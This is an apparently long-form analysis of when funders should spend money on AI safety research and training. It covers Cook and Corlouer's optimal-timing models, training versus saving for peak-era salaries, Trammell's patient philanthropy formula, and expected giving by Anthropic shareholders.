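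Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculated how quickly funders should spend the money they have set aside for AI safety. They imagine a single funder who wants to maximise the chance that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well. Each year the funder spends some money on research and some on influence over AI developers and governments, and invests the rest. If M is the remaining capital, r its growth rate, and x and y the yearly spending on research and influence, then:

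dM/dt = rM − x − y

Spending on research adds to a stock of research, R:

dR/dt = x^η × R^α + λR

The exponent η sets how quickly returns diminish. Cook and Corlouer guess 0.3, so doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more new research. The parameter α sets whether existing research makes new research cheaper (positive) or more expensive (negative), and they set it to zero. The last term, λ, is the rate at which old research gains or loses value, and they guess that it loses 3% a year. Influence follows a similar equation but loses value much faster, and it costs more each year as other groups compete for it.

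Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, S, using the same kind of formula that combined human and AI labour in the discussion of skills. If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance of success is:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(S − S₀)))

The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness rises. Extra preparation makes little difference when preparedness is very low or very high, and the most difference when it is near S₀. k sets how steep the middle of the curve is. The funder chooses the schedule with the highest average chance of success across the dates when AGI might arrive. A success counts 2% less for each year it is delayed, mainly because another catastrophe might come first.

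The best timing depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A funder that can afford to reach the steep part soon should spend quickly, but one with much less money may do better to save until it can.

Cook and Corlouer solved the model for nine cases. The table shows what share of its capital the funder should spend each year, averaged over 2022–2030.

| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
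|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Funders were spending at most 3% a year at the time, which is below the recommended rate in all nine cases. (For the hard case with a 2050 median, Cook and Corlouer also give 6.5%.) Compared with spending 4% a year indefinitely, the best schedule improves the discounted chance of success by 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median.

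These schedules all assume that the funder knows how hard the problem is and how likely AGI is in each year. In a later simulation, Cook drew almost all the inputs at random to find a schedule that would do well across many possible worlds. The best fixed spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% a year until 2030 and about 6% afterward. He warned that the simulation used few samples.

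These rates are shares of a fund that is also growing. If the capital grows by 8.5% a year, which is Cook and Corlouer's long-run guess, a funder who spends 5% of it each year will spend more dollars every year. Spending 4–6% a year is therefore not front-loading, although it was faster than funders were spending in 2022. Only the highest rates in the table, mostly for a 2030 median, clearly use up the money early.

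### Inputs from 2022

The model has about 40 inputs, and several of the values Cook chose for them now look wrong. He says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each one, "sometimes no more".

The largest problem is the model's estimate of funders' wealth. Cook and Corlouer put the wealth committed to effective altruism at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed a few weeks after they published. They estimated that this wealth had grown by 21% a year from $10 billion in 2015. Without Bankman-Fried's share, the same figures imply growth of 6–7%. Slower growth lowers the spending rate the model recommends, although even with 5% growth the recommended rate was higher than what funders were spending.

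AGI is now forecast to arrive sooner, which moves the recommendation in the opposite direction. The median Metaculus forecast was 2040 when Cook and Corlouer wrote and 2033 by early 2026. In the medium case, moving the median from 2040 to 2030 raises the recommended rate from 12% to 30%. A recommended rate for 2026 would require running the model again with current inputs.

Even an updated version of the model would provide little information about training, because its stock of research combines technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. A grant for a fellowship and a grant for an experiment both count as research spending, so the model can't be used to compare them.

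Combining people and knowledge into a single research stock also hides how quickly trained labour is lost. At a loss of 3% a year, 81% of the stock remains after seven years. If 10% of trainees leave each year and the skills of those who stay lose 5% of their value a year to changes in technology, only 33% of the original skill remains after the same period. This would favour training people closer to the peak. But the model turns money into research immediately, whereas a student may need years of training, and adding that delay would favour starting earlier.

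### Using up people instead of money

Cook and Corlouer's alternate model is closer to the choice between capacity-building and direct work. The funder starts with a stock, K, of things that grow, such as people, skills, trust and some kinds of knowledge. It can use up part of this stock at a rate x to produce work that helps immediately but soon loses its value, C:

dK/dt = rK − x

dC/dt = x^η × c − λC

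Here c is a factor that falls as competition makes useful work more expensive. With λ = 0.5, a piece of direct work loses about 40% of its value in a year. Cook and Corlouer call using up capacity in this way "crunching". A follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), gives training, hiring and investing as examples of the alternative.

The funder should at first use only up to about 3% of capacity a year for direct work if the median arrival date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, and 5–10% if it is 2030. Use is heaviest after the most likely arrival date, because if AGI hasn't arrived by then, capacity is still growing faster than the yearly chance of arrival is falling.

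Most of this apparently strong support for training comes from the assumed growth rate. Cook and Corlouer guess that capacity grows by 40% a year at first and 20% eventually. One unit of capacity left alone for ten years grows to 6.2 units at 20% a year but only 1.6 at 5%, so waiting is much less attractive at the lower rate.

A rate of 40% is close to how fast the field grew between 2017 and 2025, but many of the newcomers would have joined without any training programme. A funder needs to know how much growth an additional grant produces, but in this model capacity grows without funding and newcomers are useful immediately.

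The model also assumes that direct work uses up the researchers who do it. But someone who spends a year testing a company's AI models can still do research afterwards, and is probably better at it. Cook accepts that many activities he would count as crunching also build skills. Where that is true, a funder can pay for direct work and training at the same time, and the 3% limit doesn't apply.

Cook's follow-up is more useful for judging how much a funder should worry about the date. He compared two forecasts, with medians of 2027 and 2039. When a funder who was almost certain of the wrong forecast switched to the right one and changed their spending to match, the value of their schedule rose by 18% to 45%, depending on the model and which forecast was wrong. Shifting less than ten percentage points of probability from one forecast to the other made almost no difference. A foundation that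 gives both dates a serious chance therefore doesn't need to rewrite its budget each time a forecasting group moves its median by a few months.

### When it becomes too late to train

A training programme with a lead time of L years has to start at least L years before the hazard peak ends, or it will produce nothing in time to help during the peak.

The table shows how many peak researcher-years the $5 million grant from the worked example produces for each starting year as that date approaches. It assumes that 10% of the additional trainees leave each year and that the peak lasts from 2033 to 2035.

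| Training starts | Useful after 2 years | Useful after 5 years |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2026 | 39 | 39 |
| 2028 | 48 | 48 |
| 2029 | 53 | 34 |
| 2030 | 59 | 18 |
| 2031 | 66 | 0 |
| 2032 | 46 | 0 |
| 2033 | 24 | 0 |
| 2034 | 0 | 0 |

The yield rises as training starts later, because fewer trainees leave before the peak, and then falls quickly. A funder who knew these dates would pay for the slower training in 2028 and the quicker training in 2031. A closing date is therefore a reason to spend early on slow kinds of training, and on all kinds if the peak could come much sooner than expected, but it doesn't by itself justify spending in 2026.

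A rough rule shows how large that chance has to be. Waiting a year means that 11% more of the trainees are still in the field at the peak, and at a real return of 5% the saved money also pays for 5% more of them. Together these raise the yield by about 17%. If the only risk is that the closing date will pass during the year and make the training worthless, waiting is better when the chance of this is below:

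1 − 0.9/1.05 = 14%

Including the loss of skill to changes in technology raises the threshold to about 19%.

Ord gives a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, or roughly 4% a year. On this calculation alone, someone who shares his view should wait, while someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 should not. On that timeline, though, it is already too late for many kinds of training.

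The rule leaves out several benefits of starting early. Trainees do useful work before the peak, and some become mentors who train others. Programme staff learn from each cohort how to choose and teach the next. A funder who waited until 2031 would also find it hard to place everyone at once. These benefits could outweigh a 17% gain from waiting a year, especially for people likely to become mentors.

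Ord doesn't recommend waiting. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first. He also thinks that people already working on AI risk have hedged strongly against an early arrival, perhaps too strongly. For a funder, this suggests running both fellowships and slower training instead of planning everything around one date.

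### Training compared with saving for salaries

A funder could also skip training, invest the money and use it to hire researchers at the peak. Let c be the training cost of a peak researcher-year, r the real return on investments and n the number of years until the peak. Training is the better purchase if:

c × (1 + r)^n < the extra price of equally good labour at the peak

The extra price is the amount above an ordinary salary that the funder would have to pay to attract someone who would not otherwise do safety work. The ordinary salary cancels out because the funder would pay it in either case.

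In the favourable worked example, training costs $94,000 per peak researcher-year and the middle of the peak is five years away. Invested at 5% a year, $94,000 would grow to about $120,000 by then. If an equally good researcher would then cost less than $120,000 a year above an ordinary salary, saving is better.

The next table repeats the calculation for other peaks. Its last column uses the central guesses for additionality, changes in technology and movement into capabilities work. It leaves out any fall in researchers' value caused by AI labour, which would affect hired researchers just as much as trained ones.

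| Three-year peak | Wait | Break-even extra price, favourable example | Break-even extra price, central guesses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2030–32 | 5 years | $120,000 | $264,000 |
| 2033–35 | 8 years | $191,000 | $489,000 |
| 2050–52 | 25 years | $2.6 million | $16 million |

If an ordinary salary is $100,000, training and saving break even in the favourable example when the funder has to offer a total salary of $220,000. Some private organisations already paid that much in early 2024, so the two options are close in this example. Under the central guesses, the break-even salary is $364,000, and saving looks better unless salaries rise a lot. For a peak in 2050, saving is better at almost any plausible salary. A return of 8.5% instead of 5% would raise the $120,000 in the table to $141,000.

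All of this assumes that the funder can find equally good people outside the field, which is much more realistic for supervised work than for agenda-setting. If the only people who can do the job are already doing it, a higher offer just moves them between safety organisations without adding any labour. The price of hiring additional labour is then effectively infinite, so training is the better choice however much it costs, provided that the work is worth the money.

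### What saved money could still buy

Money might also lose its usefulness in the final months before AGI. Cook and Corlouer considered a "fire alarm", in which funders learn that AGI is about to arrive and can spend their savings quickly. When funders had six months' warning and spent 10% of their money in that time, the value of the result was 36% higher than with no warning, so money spent late was still quite useful.

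But Cook and Corlouer expected spending during the warning to produce very little research. They guessed that doubling research spending then would add less than 4% to new research, compared with 23% in normal times. By then, perhaps only a few people, possibly inside the leading AI company, would have the access and knowledge to do anything useful. Outsiders might panic or lose interest in being paid. Cook and Corlouer also gave reasons to expect the opposite, such as clearer knowledge of the danger and greater willingness to work on it, but found these less convincing.

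Savings might be more useful for buying AI labour. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment cost about $4 an hour, so $120,000 buys 30,000 hours. If those agents can do the work that matters, saving is far better than training almost anyone.

The most capable systems may cost much more. In a December 2025 essay, Ord used METR's data to estimate the cost of using AI agents for work that would take a software engineer an hour. The models he examined cost between 40 cents and $40 at their most efficient, compared with about $120 for the engineer. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 for an hour's worth of work near the limit of its abilities. At that price, $120,000 buys about two months' worth of an engineer's work. Ord suspected the prices for OpenAI's models were too high, and all of these models are now old. But he also found some evidence that each new level of ability is more expensive when it first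 appears, and safety researchers may need those new abilities at the hazard peak.

They would also compete with AI companies for the same computing power, and they would still need people who could tell good results from bad. A funder could therefore reasonably keep some money for AI labour and spend some on training the people who will supervise it.

Savings left over after the peak may be worth nothing. If advanced AI has caused a catastrophe, nobody will be left to spend them, and if all has gone well, the problem they were meant to solve may be over. Cook has since said he thinks capital most likely won't be useful after superintelligence, and that this favours giving more aggressively. A foundation with other causes to support can worry less about leftover savings, provided money still works much as it does now.

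### The case for patience

The philosophical and economic case for waiting predates the current alarm about AI. In Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more*, the economist Philip Trammell argues that many donors should invest their money for a long time before giving it away. Investments grow, and later donors will know more about what works, which is Ord's nearsightedness effect applied to money.

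Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, gives a formula for the share of a fund that a lone spender should use each year:

share = (rγ − r + δ) / γ

Here r is the return on investments, δ is how much less the spender values a benefit for each year it is delayed, and γ measures how quickly extra spending becomes less useful. If every doubling of spending adds the same amount of value, γ is 1 and the share of the fund to spend each year equals δ, so someone who values benefits 2% less for each year of delay should spend 2% a year. Someone who gives the future full weight then has no best schedule, because waiting longer is always better.

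AI affects the recommended spending rate through δ. A fully patient donor may still think there is a 4% chance each year that the money will become useless, because a catastrophe has happened or the danger has passed. Adding that chance to δ raises the recommended spending to 4% a year. A 20% chance raises it to 20%, well within the range of Cook and Corlouer's results. Patient and impatient donors can therefore share the same values and economic assumptions, and disagree mainly about how soon the money will become useless.

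The formula works best when that chance is roughly constant. If the hazard peaks, the chance rises and then falls, so a donor who was right to be patient in 2015 may be wrong to be patient in 2026. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* also acknowledges having no simple model or evidence of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

Most of Trammell's paper is about what happens when several funders support the same cause. In the simplest version, an impatient funder pays for everything at first while a patient one spends nothing, and later the patient funder pays for everything. This happens even if their preferences differ only slightly. If a patient funder provides a small share of the money and the other funders are impatient, a rule forcing it to spend a minimum amount each year can be almost as bad for it as losing its whole budget.

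An individual donor should therefore consider what other funders are likely to do, which Cook and Corlouer's model leaves out because it has only one funder. If large foundations are already paying for fellowships as fast as the programmes can use the money, a patient donor can save money to pay researchers' wages during the peak. Saving in this case wouldn't mean the field as a whole was spending too early.

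Patience can also mean investing in people. Sempere and Trammell wrote *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* to help effective altruists, who mostly relied on intuition, decide how to use their money and labour. In their model, people can do direct work or help the movement grow. A funder could be patient with money by investing it, or patient with labour by spending money now on recruitment.

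Their framework suits this question better than one that contains only money, but it wasn't designed for a peak within a few years. *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (Sempere 2020), an early draft of the work, plots its results over 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years. A five-year delay hardly matters over such periods, but it can determine whether a student finishes a doctorate before 2033.

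### Giving before Anthropic's shareholders

The strongest recent argument for giving early is that donations may be less useful once Anthropic's employees start giving on a large scale. This argument doesn't depend on when AI becomes dangerous. Many of the company's early employees sympathise with effective altruism and own shares that have become very valuable. Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, expected them to give away perhaps billions of dollars once they could sell. Organisations he wanted to support might then have more money than they could use well, so he considered giving some of his savings in 2025, in addition to the half of his income he usually gives.

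Kaufman's example is a charity that will receive $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 can give it all now or split it evenly between the two years. The second $100,000 raises this year's budget by 9% if the donor gives it now, but next year's by only 1% if the donor waits. Kaufman told a reader that his main point was about growth, since a charity that has $1.2 million this year can hire and prepare, and so make better use of $10 million next year.

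This applies particularly well to training. An organisation can't quickly turn a sudden $10 million into experienced researchers, but it can hire people whose training an earlier donor funded. David Manheim, commenting on Kaufman's essay, suggested funding more training in interpretability for this reason. He doubted that Anthropic money would do much for groups that campaign for a pause in AI development, so programmes that train campaigners may not be able to count on it.

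The money may also come late or not at all. When Kaufman wrote, the forecast on a prediction market was that Anthropic would go public in June 2027. Michael Dickens guessed a 30% chance that it would do so by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance that it never would. He recalled how much the movement had relied on money from FTX before FTX collapsed. Nick Laing expected many employees to become less generous as they became rich, and pointed out that few young people give away millions after a windfall.

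Another objection, from Vasco Grilo, is that if a tenfold increase in funding was likely, large funders should already have moved money from later years to earlier ones, until a dollar did about as much good in each. Total funding from effective altruists was about $900 million a year, so a tenfold increase would mean donations of $9 billion, or 3% of Anthropic's value at the time. The objection holds only if large funders saw the money coming and found enough good projects to spend more on.

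Since then the commitments have become clearer. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Employees can also sell shares before a public sale if their company arranges for investors to buy them, as OpenAI did when its staff sold $6.6 billion worth. But a pledge doesn't set when the money will be given or to whom, and people discussing Bergal's essay in 2026 still described this money as yet to come.

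Kaufman's and Trammell's arguments both imply that a small donor should give when others are giving less, which means now if most of the money will come later. The advice is different for someone who owns Anthropic shares, because their donations are part of the money expected later. By selling a few shares early to pay for training, they could make all of that later money more useful. If several large donors each wait for someone else to do this, they will all find fewer people to fund.

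### How fast the field can grow

Even if early money is worth more, a funder can lose much of the benefit by spending it too quickly. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a year's new research rises with the 0.3 power of spending. A funder that spends $40 million evenly over four years therefore gets 2.6 times as much research as one that spends it all in one year. Spending 40% of the money in the first year, then 30%, 20% and 10%, produces only 2–3% less than an even schedule, so even a small advantage from early training could justify moderate front-loading.

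The model may overestimate the returns from a burst of spending, because it leaves out how much the funder spent the year before. Cook and Corlouer suggest that increasing spending more slowly could give better returns, but they omitted this effect to keep the model solvable. They also thought funders had too few people to assess grants and too few good projects that could expand. The supply of trusted mentors similarly limits training.

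Between 1998 and 2003, the US Congress roughly doubled the medical research budget of the National Institutes of Health, from about $14 billion to $27 billion, but the budget then stopped keeping pace with inflation. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen argue that this rapid growth and sudden slowdown damaged the careers of the young researchers the money had attracted. Laboratories had expanded, more people were competing for grants, and applicants became less likely to win one. Freeman and Van Reenen recommend that governments increase research spending more smoothly.

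Some of the money may also go into higher pay without producing more research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee found that federal research spending in the United States raised scientists' wages significantly, because their number can't increase quickly. He concluded that ignoring this wage increase could make such spending look 30–50% more effective than it is. For example, if a funder increases its salary budget by 20% and wages rise by 10%, it can employ only 9% more researchers.

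The comparison with AI safety is inexact because the field is tiny compared with the market for software engineers and machine learning researchers, so hiring a few hundred more of them will hardly affect their pay. Experienced safety researchers are much scarcer, and a burst of hiring could easily raise their pay. Training eases this shortage, but only after a delay, which is a reason to expand training before expanding research budgets.

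The NIH's experience also suggests keeping some money back to pay the people a programme trains. In the worked example, with a peak in 2030–32, the additional researchers' wages cost twice as much as the training. If no company, government or other donor will pay those wages, a funder with $15 million can spend only a third of it on training at the start. If it spends more, some of its trainees will be looking for other work when the peak arrives.
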